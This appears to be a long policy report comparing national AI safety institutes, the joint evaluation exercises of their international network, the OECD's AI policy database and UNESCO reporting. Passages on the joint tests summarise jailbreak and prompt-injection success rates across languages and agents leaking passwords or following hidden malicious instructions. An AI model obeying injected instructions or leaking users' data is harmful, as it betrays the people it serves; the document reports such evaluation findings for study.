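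In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's "invaluable work" but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps, the second of which is the lack of a statutory power to obtain models. Others are that companies' safety claims are not independently checked, that incident reporting is not compulsory and that nobody has the power to stop a release.

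The first gap on the list is that Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much. This matters as much for progress reports as for safety. Without a threshold, a success rate of 60 per cent on self-copying tests is neither a pass nor a fail. The institute can report that the rate has risen, but not that a model has become too risky. The committee wants the government to set these limits and answer to Parliament for them.

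A legal right of access would also have limits. As the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A company that disliked a demand might delay its British launch, and the institute might lose some of the informal help it gets now. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make the institute less dependent on early access by having it do more research and help build a British industry of private AI testers. Britain could do both, but only a legal power would address the problem that the White House's request exposed, and only for companies within British jurisdiction.

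British governments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, so a formal answer is due by mid-January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked some of the questions and published a transcript. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records four principles from the Prime Minister: people must control AI at every level; developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly; independent experts must be able to check how companies manage risk; and AI should serve the good of humanity.

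Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report, and several do. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, and they would need some kind of access to models. But he did not announce a law to provide that access. He offered the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, likewise presents his statement as a call for nations to act together. The gap in British law that the committee identified therefore remains.

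Burnham also read from a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), which he had received the day before and which his office then published. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two and a half years earlier, the institute had been telling the public how many people it had hired. Its warning to the Prime Minister that its staff might not be able to solve the problem in time is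 more useful, and it would be a mistake to mark Britain down for it against a country whose institute had sent no such letter.

### Other countries' institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. The table lists the British figures alongside those for nine bodies elsewhere. Most of the foreign budget figures come from the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues and may be out of date. A dash means the information is missing from the table, not that the answer is zero or that the body publishes nothing.

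| Body | Founded or announced | Budget and period | Staff | Legal powers | Recent public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30; a further £120 million, period not given | Over 100 technical staff | Cannot compel companies to share models | Letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026 |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/2025 | – | No regulatory powers in 2024 | Had stopped publishing research by November 2026 |
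| Japan | February 2024 | "Unclear" in 2024 | – | No regulatory powers in 2024 | – |
| Canada | By May 2024 | C$50 million, period not given | – | – | – |
| France | – | "Unclear" in 2024 | – | – | – |
| EU AI Office | – | – | – | Regulates AI across the EU market | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – | – |
| India | – | – | – | – | – |
| Australia | – | – | – | – | – |

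Only the British and American budgets have a stated period, so only those two can be compared by year, even roughly. The £240 million covers four financial years, or £60 million a year if the institute spends it evenly. The American $10 million is a yearly amount if "2024/2025" means a single financial year. At the exchange rate of October 2026, £60 million is about $80 million, so the British institute seems to have about eight times as much money a year as the American one.

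That ratio is unreliable. The American figure dates from before the centre changed its name and remit, while the British figure is planned funding that runs to 2030. The department's chart of its actual spending in 2025–26, £15.5 billion in all, has no separate entry for the institute. The White House's request in September also shows that American agencies were reviewing new models too. If some of those agencies have their own budgets for the work, the centre's $10 million understates what the United States spends on testing.

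Britain's yearly figure has also become less certain. Before the October 2026 budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a larger package, described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), that was also meant to help British AI firms grow. If the institute spends the extra money evenly over the same four years, it will have £90 million a year. If it spends it all in one year, it will have £180 million that year and £60 million in each of the others.

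For Canada even this much is impossible. C$50 million is C$25 million a year over two years and C$5 million a year over ten.

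## What the institutes' shared tests make comparable

The Canadian and British institutes can test the same AI model and see whether they get the same result, even though Canada's C$50 million cannot be compared with Britain's budget. Their forum for this is the Network, which they launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with the institutes or government offices of Australia, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States.

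The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had announced the Network at the Seoul summit that May. Italy and Germany were possible members because they had signed the summit's statement on safety science, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis from a Washington think tank. In September the United States named Kenya as the final member instead. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the members announced three things at the launch: more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (material that AI generates), a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and the findings of a first joint test. They have since published two more joint tests.

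### Three joint tests

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls the first shared test a "proof-of-concept". In it, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The American institute ran one of the benchmarks in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

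*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which the members ran in early 2025 alongside a smaller one on cybersecurity. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated all or part of the set into nine languages, including French and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute then gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes graded the same answers in languages they knew, and their grades overrode the model's when the two differed.

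On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was about agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, call it the Network's largest so far. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files. In one task, for instance, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. A safe agent leaves that tweet out or asks the user about it. Two models acted as agents, two more as judges, and people again had the final say. The agents passed only 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average.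 (Seah and colleagues warn against a direct comparison with the second exercise, because the models and topics were different.)

A pass could mean different things. Refusing counted as a pass on malicious tasks but a failure on harmless ones, so the French institute advised looking at each kind of task separately. The Canadian institute noticed that one agent leaked less in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the agent was worse at following a hidden malicious instruction in Farsi. If so, the agent will become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

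Britain led the other part, on hacking. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles from two benchmarks. They started from common settings, then changed one thing at a time. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. One model, labelled E, solved about two thirds of the easier set and a tenth of the harder one. An institute that published only a "success rate on hacking tasks" could truthfully report either figure.

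Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affected scores. On the easier benchmark, Model E's average score fell by about 39 per cent from the lowest temperature to the highest, while Model F's changed much less. Seah and colleagues accidentally swap the two models in their list of key findings. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success.

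### One set of answers, two graders

The second exercise shows how much a result can depend on the grader. One of the two models answered 400 prompts in Japanese. The judge model rated 41 of the answers unacceptable, while Japanese annotators rated 81 of the same answers unacceptable, including those 41.

| | Judge model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 359 | 319 |
| Unacceptable answers | 41 | 81 |
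| Share unacceptable | 10% | 20% |

Now suppose that Norvia's institute relies on the judge and Estmark's on the annotators. Both institutes grade the same 400 answers and make no arithmetic mistakes, but Norvia reports that the model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and Estmark reports one time in five. A journalist might take the difference to mean that the model is more dangerous in Estmark, or that Estmark's institute is better at finding faults.

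Across all the languages, these disagreements arose most often when a model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, because the judge often treated the warning as enough. In the second exercise as a whole, the judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and on more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages. In the third exercise, the rate ranged from 15 to 41 per cent, depending on the language and the judge.

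Human verdicts have problems too. The Japanese annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them. In South Korea, the four reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

Changing the language can shift a result even more than changing the grader. The Japanese institute also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text to make a model ignore its instructions. Attacks on the same model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

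Some of these language gaps may come from the translation rather than the model. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", a much more innocent request. Another prompt, about getting round the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, made little sense to the Canadian annotators because the copyright had expired in Canada, so even an accurate translation can change what a prompt tests.

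### How closely the institutes' results matched

The exercises give only partial evidence on whether two institutes that run the same test get the same result. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computer set-ups, but Vij and colleagues do not present those results alongside Singapore's. They do report that repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough for them to use a single run of each.

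The numbers that readers can compare themselves are hard to interpret. If 63.7 per cent of the Japanese attacks succeeded, about 36 per cent failed, but in the main findings around 50 per cent of the answers to jailbreaks in Japanese were acceptable for at least one model. The gap could come from a different run or grader. It could also come from a different model, because the models are labelled A and B in the main text but 1 and 2 in the Japanese section.

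The third exercise has a smaller mismatch. The Canadian institute reports that Model A passed 57.1 per cent of tasks in English, while the French institute reports 60 per cent, perhaps because they treated unclear cases differently. They agree on about 24 per cent for Model B. The gap for Model A is only four or five tasks out of 156. But Singapore's annotators found that the agents' overall pass rate was also three percentage points lower in Hindi than in English, so differences in how the institutes score results can be as large as the differences between languages they were trying to measure.

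For the hacking puzzles, Seah and colleagues break down the results by model, benchmark and setting, but not by institute. They also found faults in the puzzles. One set of instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. If three institutes share a faulty puzzle, they may all get the same wrong result.

### Who did which part

Governments can all truthfully say that they took part in these exercises, but their roles differed. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, for example, states in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) that the Australian government "contributed". Australia ran its own tests in that exercise, while the United States only gave input on the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues used public records to count the exercises in which each member had a recorded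 role, led, or ran models.

| Member | Recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This is a better basis for comparing institutes than a list of participants, though it is little guide to how well any of them did the work. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, using its own software and grading rules. Adan and colleagues argue that an institute in this position contributes to evaluations without gaining the means to carry them out independently. Canada is rich and also has no recorded model runs, so money alone does not explain how the work was divided. Both countries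 may have chosen their roles, and the published accounts may leave out some of what they did. The lack of recorded runs is therefore weak evidence of what either institute can do.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used an American government version of the harder hacking benchmark. Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise by October 2026.

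### From joint tests to common guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, where they renamed the Network and made Britain its coordinator. They also settled on eight points about good evaluation, which they published the following February. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should

- decide what an evaluation is for before they start;
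- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose settings to suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
- check the quality of both the design and the results;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give the uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

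Few evaluators would object to any of this, but the members left harder questions open. They did not agree on whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what to prioritize when money and time are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. The template matters most for comparing countries, because it is much easier to see where institutes' tests differ when they all fill in the same form. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, calls the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

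The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had written papers on the open questions by the time the members met again in Seoul in July 2026. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back material such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. France advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision their work will inform, and to begin with light tests.

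The Network also completed its first guidance that summer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is mainly for outside organisations that test other people's models. It covers tests that a computer grades, often by using another model as judge, and asks evaluators to record

- the purpose of the test and exactly what it is meant to measure;
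- the version of the model and the company whose servers ran it, since the same model can perform differently on different services;
- settings such as temperature and reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering);
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them;
- every change to the prompts, with the reason for it and its effect;
- the uncertainty of the results, and any sign that the model knew it was being tested.

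Evaluators should also check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. In the Japanese example, this would have shown that the judge was missing half of the unacceptable answers. Evaluators should adjust prompts on one set of questions and compute the final score on another. Someone who tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, and the model may do worse on new ones.

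Under the guidance, evaluators should grade all models by the same criteria, because otherwise the scores will reflect differences in grading. But they may prompt each model differently to measure the most it can do, since a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score. Two institutes can therefore both follow the guidance and publish different scores for the same model. Readers can find out why if both institutes have recorded their choices.

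The guidance leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people with a task, and the interpretation of results. The second joint exercise tested safeguards and the third tested agents, so the guidance does not fully cover either. It also leaves out the types of test behind several of the British institute's best-known results, including those on the effort needed to jailbreak models and on novices planning laboratory work. The members say they will turn to agents next. Until then, the common method applies mainly to simpler tests of what models know and can do.

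Even a perfect common method would not rank countries because, as with the British results, a score measures the model and not the country that tested it. Shared tests could, however, be a fair way to compare the institutes' competence at testing, which is one part of a national safety programme. The Network could give all ten members the same model and questions, ask each to run and grade the test alone, and publish the results side by side. An institute whose results were far from the rest would have to find out why.

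### The new name and the countries outside

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to its *Mission statement* (2024). Its present name refers only to measurement, evaluation and science. The change can easily be read as a retreat from safety, especially as the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

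The members give other reasons. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Narayan said that its mission was to build trust. NIST says the American centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". These purposes differ, but a government that wants people to trust AI enough to use it and one that wants to limit Chinese influence can both support better measurement, which may be why the members could agree on it.

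The joint tests were about methods from the beginning. Even before the Network changed its name, the main aim of the third exercise was to improve testing, not to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In this respect, the new name describes the Network's work more accurately than the old one.

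The range of work the network might have done has still narrowed. Before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to work towards common standards for safety frameworks, the plans for managing risk that companies had promised in Seoul. Such standards would cover what developers do after a test reveals a danger, which the eight points and the guidance do not address.

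The same ten members were still on the list in July 2026, and neither China nor India was among them. India has its own institute, and the Network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu, but Singapore's institute handled Hindi and Canada's handled Telugu. The judge models' assessments differed most from people's in those two languages and Kiswahili, and an Indian member could help find out why.

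China's absence is harder to remedy while the United States sees the Network as a way to counter authoritarian governments. It also matters more for comparisons, because China produces many of the strongest open models, including the two whose hacking skills the British institute compared with those of closed models. If a Chinese laboratory published a different score for one of them, the cause could be the language, the grader, the temperature or the choice of puzzles, and the two sides have no joint exercise to find out which.

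## How the OECD collects national AI policies from governments

China and India are outside the Network, but both have reported AI policies to the OECD. Reporting takes far less effort than a joint test. A government appoints a national contact point, who fills in an online survey, and the answers go into a public database. OECD staff use the database when they report to the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, on how far countries follow the OECD's AI principles.

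The Council adopted these principles in May 2019 as part of its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. Five of the ten describe trustworthy AI, including one called "robustness, security and safety". The other five are advice to governments on matters such as research and skills. By the end of 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation, eight of them from outside the OECD. The Council had asked for a report on implementation within five years, and the OECD (2024) delivered the *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* in April 2024.

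### From a ministry to the Council

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal institutions to publish an impact assessment before they use an automated system to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them.

Officials reporting a national AI policy can consult the OECD's *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, updated in February 2023. The survey has three main questions, which cover how the government coordinates its AI policy, what it is doing about the OECD's five recommendations to governments, and how it deals with the ethical challenges of AI. Safety comes up only in the third question, as one example in a list that also includes fairness and transparency.

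The official describes the policy and answers questions about its budget, the groups it is for, the principles it serves and whether anyone has evaluated it. The official also picks from 25 policy instruments. For a rule on automated decisions, the guidance suggests "Emerging AI-related regulation". If none fits, the official should choose the closest one.

Contact points may leave even a mandatory question blank if they don't have the answer, though they should let the OECD know. This is sensible, because an official who had to enter a budget might guess. But someone using the database can't tell whether a blank budget means the policy has no money of its own or the official couldn't find out the amount.

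The OECD invites contact points to update their entries twice a year, and they can correct what their predecessors wrote. They still depend on what other ministries tell them. OECD staff acknowledged to Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, that contact points may lack complete or current information from all the agencies working on AI (Aaronson, *Building Trust in AI*, 2023). Aaronson went through the whole database in 2022 and found the Canadian directive among 170 initiatives that the OECD had grouped under its principles for trustworthy AI.

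The report to the Council cites the directive as evidence of progress on both transparency and safety. OECD staff describe what the directive requires, but they do not say how many assessments Canadian institutions have published or mention any system that an institution changed or dropped because of an assessment. The Council could not tell from this account whether the directive had made any automated decision safer.

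### The 2024 report

In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them. If all 47 took part, they averaged about 18 entries each, compared with about seven for the other 23 jurisdictions. The adherents may have been doing more, but they had also promised to follow the principles, which gave them more reason to report.

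The OECD reviewed the principles one at a time, using examples from the database. For all ten, staff concluded that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents", though on skills and jobs they wanted governments to do more to monitor how AI affects the labour market. But selecting examples could hardly have led to any other conclusion, because with hundreds of initiatives to choose from, staff could find several good ones for every principle even if most countries had done nothing about it.

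The examples listed under safety are also only loosely related to the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley. They include impact assessments in Canada and Mexico, a Turkish project to catalogue national data, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. Britain's AI Safety Institute is listed under international cooperation instead. However, OECD staff did address the debate about losing control of AI. They suggested adding to the safety principle that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that might cause undue harm.

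To supplement the database, the OECD sent a questionnaire in December 2023 to the delegates on its working party on AI governance. It asked about their difficulties with the principles and the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Staff wrote that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks. Yet the chart of these answers covers only seven respondents, or 15 per cent of the 46 adherents, and they had to choose five risks from a preset list. The chart of opportunities covers seventeen respondents.

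OECD staff described information on public funding for AI research as "imprecise and difficult to compare". Their own examples covered different periods and kinds of spending. France had allocated €445 million for 2018 to 2022. The American figure, $1.8 billion for 2023 alone, was a funding request and excluded defence. The European Union had allocated €1 billion a year, including money from two of its general research and digital programmes.

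### Two entries in the present database

In July 2025, the OECD replaced the database with a redesigned version called the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (Price, 2025, *Introducing GAIIN*). It is now called the OECD.AI Policy Navigator. It covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to the OECD's *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

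Each entry now shows who added it and who last changed it. This is an improvement because entries and edits do not always come from the government concerned. For example, an OECD analyst wrote *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), while a contact point submitted *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for UNESCO's global agreement on AI ethics.

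| Field | *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* | *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One country's AI safety institute | A voluntary agreement between countries |
| Date of the policy | Announced November 2024 | Adopted 23 November 2021 |
| Added by | OECD analyst, 20 July 2026 | National contact point, 11 May 2026 |
| Updated by | OECD analyst, 28 July 2026 | OECD analyst, 17 May 2026 |
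| What the summary covers | Testing advanced models, developing test methods, working with other countries | Values, principles and policy actions over the whole life of an AI system |

The Canadian entry was written by an analyst and is not a self-report as the term is used here. It also shows signs of distance from the institute. The analyst used the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" seven months after the Network had changed it. The date of November 2024 is probably that of the institute's launch, since Britain's institute had already reported in May that it would work with a Canadian counterpart.

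The label "National contact point" on the UNESCO entry is also misleading because UNESCO is an international organisation. The OECD accepts entries from the contact points of such organisations as well as from national ones, and evidently uses the same label for both.

Both summaries describe purposes. The Canadian one lists what the institute is meant to do but does not give the number of models it has tested. The survey's questions about budget and evaluation would be far more useful than the summary for comparing the institute with another country's, provided both countries had answered them for the same period.

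### Why counting initiatives fails

The simplest way to compare countries with this database is to count their entries. In *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI*, the first version of her study, Aaronson (2022) lists the ten governments with the most entries. The EU came first with 58, followed by the United States with 55 and Britain with 50. Turkey and Germany had 32 each, and Colombia had 29 to Japan's 23.

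OECD staff told Aaronson that some contact points reported everything their country did and others reported less. A country's total therefore depends partly on how diligent one official is, and the totals are not enough to conclude that Colombia was doing more about AI than Japan.

The number of entries also depends on what counts as one initiative. The OECD's list of *AI initiatives from Canada* has a single entry for the national strategy of June 2026, although the strategy has six pillars, ranging from protecting democracy to building computing infrastructure. The safety institute also has one entry. The database itself is also an entry in its own listings, as *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025).

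Suppose Norvia passes a law that bars companies from releasing an advanced AI model until an independent laboratory has tested it, and its contact point records the law as one entry. Estmark passes no law but publishes a six-part strategy, holds a workshop, appoints an advisory group and pays for some doctoral scholarships. If its contact point lists each part of the strategy separately, Estmark has nine entries. Both contact points have followed the rules, but a ranking by number of entries would wrongly put Estmark ahead of Norvia.

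Real entries have similar problems. Aaronson found that Australia had listed its doctoral scholarships in AI twice, under slightly different names. She classed one Portuguese entry as irrelevant because it was about simplifying paperwork and did not mention AI. Only Argentina and Egypt had listed their part in UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement, although other countries had also taken part.

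Counting only one type of initiative would help a little, but the types are hard to separate. Aaronson made her own categories because she found the OECD's unclear, and she admitted that many entries fitted two or more of hers. She counted any planning document from a public body as a strategy, which gave her 174 strategies from 62 governments, almost three each. The OECD counted only strategies for a whole government and found 41 among its adherents in January 2024.

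The OECD's totals for each AI principle overlap. In its 2024 report, the OECD linked more than 300 initiatives to inclusive growth, about 290 to research, 400 to digital infrastructure and data, and over 200 to skills. These add up to nearly 1,200, more than the entire database held at the time, so the OECD must have counted many initiatives under more than one principle.

The growth of the database also doesn't show how much more governments are doing. The number of entries rose from 814 in August 2022 to over 1,300 in the redesigned version, but the number of jurisdictions and organisations also rose, and OECD analysts add entries themselves. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) describes a plan to add initiatives from the OECD's monitoring of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, which may also raise European totals. Anyone who compared France with Japan before and after that update could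 mistake newly added entries for new policies. The OECD's planned AI index calls for the same caution because it was to draw partly on this database.

### Whether governments evaluate their programmes

Aaronson's main concern was whether anyone had checked that the programmes work, which is a better question than how many a country has. Of the 814 entries in August 2022, 30 were blank and four were duplicates. Governments had marked 48 of the remaining 780 as evaluated.

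Aaronson looked for the evaluations themselves. She distinguished evaluations, which examine whether a programme has met its objectives, from reports, which describe the programme. She also expected evaluations to have a clear method. The final version of her study gives these results for the 48 entries.

| What Aaronson found | Entries |
|---|---|
| An evaluation with a clear method | 4 |
| A supposed evaluation with no method, which she treated as in progress | 3 |
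| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report instead of an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document she could not translate | 1 |

Four out of 814 is about 0.5 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because some of the 27 entries without a link may have had an evaluation that nobody attached, and other governments may have evaluated programmes without ticking the box. The 814 also include items that few people would think to evaluate, such as 31 published reports. But even if all 48 labels were correct, governments would have evaluated only 6 per cent of the 780 usable entries.

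The four evaluations that Aaronson describes in the earlier version make the result look worse, because only one was about a national AI policy. That was a 2020 assessment of Canada's AI strategy by the consultancy Accenture and CIFAR, the research organisation that had received C$125 million to support the strategy. The others covered a Canadian genomics body, a Danish innovation fund and, in 2011, Norway's data protection authority. None of the four was about the safety of advanced AI. Aaronson considered them all useful and credible, but not completely independent.

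The Norwegian evaluators found that the data protection authority was at times overwhelmed and had fallen behind in its duties. A contact point describing the same authority in a survey would have little reason to mention this. By contrast, Germany marked its AI strategy as evaluated and linked to an update with two pages on progress, summarising the measures taken so far. Japanese officials wrote in their document that they had met some of their goals, but explained little about how they knew.

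The OECD replied to a draft of the study that most of the initiatives had begun in 2019 or 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. It also said it encouraged governments to evaluate their initiatives and to think about the data they would need. Aaronson objected that some programmes were decades old. A few were, such as an Italian computing consortium from 1969, but governments had presumably added AI to these much later. For most of the initiatives, the OECD's point was reasonable in 2022.

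That defence has weakened with time. By early 2024 the programmes from 2019 were about five years old, and the OECD wrote that mechanisms for monitoring and evaluation were "still rare". It named Canada, which had an observatory to track its strategy, as an exception, and expected other countries to do the same as their strategies matured. An earlier OECD survey, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, used initiatives reported by May 2023 and covered national frameworks for monitoring and evaluation, which are only plans for evaluations.

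More recent evidence is indirect. In September 2025 the OECD found that most governments lacked the processes for "holistic measurement" of the effects of AI in their own work, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025). The finding concerns AI in public services rather than the AI policies Aaronson studied, but it gives little reason to think that evaluation has since become routine. Repeating her count with the current database would show whether it has.

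Aaronson proposed that the OECD organise peer reviews of major AI programmes, as it already does for development aid. In a peer review, officials from other countries examine a government's work and can ask about what it left out. There is some demand for this among governments, as some adherents used the questionnaire for the 2024 report to recommend a system for monitoring and reporting progress on the principles, with benchmarks and case studies.

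### What the system does well

Despite her criticisms, Aaronson called the OECD's website the world's best source of information on public policies for AI. A civil servant drafting rules for automated decisions can look up other countries that have chosen the same policy instrument, read summaries in one language and then find the original texts. The database also covers countries with very different political systems and incomes, and none of the summits produced a similar record.

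The OECD's policy collection works best as a starting point. When the consultancy Oxera (2026) used it to map AI policies in June 2026, its staff checked whether the entries were current, relevant and complete, and replaced titles and links where necessary. They also had to sort the EU's policies by type, because the OECD had not done so.

The OECD's most useful contribution to comparison may be its definition of an AI system. The OECD Council revised it in November 2023 to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate content, such as chatbots, and that a system's objectives may be implicit. The Council also recognised that some systems keep changing after people start using them. The EU adopted the updated definition in its AI Act, as did the Council of Europe in its convention on AI and human rights.

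A shared definition of an AI system at least gives officials in different countries the same test to apply. Without it, one government might count a spreadsheet formula that ranks benefit claims as AI while another left it out, and their registers of AI systems would differ even if their offices used identical software. But the definition covers only what an AI system is. To count something as an "initiative", contact points need little more than a government role and a mention of AI.

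## UNESCO and UNDP country assessments

The OECD collects individual policies, while UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asks about a country as a whole. It does this in two ways, both based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021. UNESCO expects every member to report periodically on how it is carrying out the Recommendation. It also offers voluntary readiness assessments, which it carries out together with governments. In its first periodic report, sent in February 2025, Germany's government stated that it had not done a readiness assessment and was not interested in one.

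### The periodic reports

The first questions in the questionnaire for the periodic reports cover whether the government has shared the Recommendation with ministries, whether there is a translation, and what events have promoted it. Later questions cover which ministries are responsible for AI, whether the country has a national AI strategy, and whether it has binding laws that mention AI, algorithms or machine learning.

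Germany's federal and state governments agreed on their answers with help from outside experts. On promotion, they listed outputs, namely 14 ministries and other federal offices that knew of the Recommendation and a long series of events, including a workshop on AI and gender equality for around 40 experts. Germany could also answer "yes" to the question about having a strategy, because it published one in 2018 and updated it in 2020. But so many governments now have a strategy that this answer does little to distinguish them.

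UNESCO's recommendations on artists, historic cities and museums have a four-year reporting cycle. If the AI reports follow the same cycle, the next round will be around 2029, which is a long wait for news about advanced AI. The British institute's Trends Report gives an eight-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can manage. At that rate, the length would grow 64-fold in the four years between reports.

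UNESCO staff combine the replies into a consolidated report, which goes to a committee of its Executive Board and then to the General Conference of all members. The Recommendation on Open Science, also from November 2021, gives a rough idea of how many governments answer a new questionnaire. By June 2025, 77 countries, about 40 per cent of the membership, had reported on it, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025). The share for AI may differ. The early findings on open science were broad, with some countries describing better coordination and new national platforms, and others having trouble with low awareness and fragmented systems.

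### What UNESCO learned from its reports on culture

More detailed evidence comes from reporting on culture. In *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations*, Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders (2024) of UNESCO's internal evaluation office examined how governments report on heritage, museums and the arts. They interviewed 27 staff and ten outside experts, and received survey answers from 216 people in 110 countries.

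In the latest cycle, 99 per cent of the parties to the World Heritage Convention in the regions due to report did so. For the recommendations on artists, historic cities and museums, 35, 36 and 21 per cent of member states reported. Much of the gap probably exists because conventions bind the countries that join them, while recommendations are not binding. Funding may also explain some of it. UNESCO had no budget for training countries to report on museums, and the reporting rate for that recommendation fell from 29 to 21 per cent. The AI Recommendation is not binding either, but AI gets far more political attention than museums.

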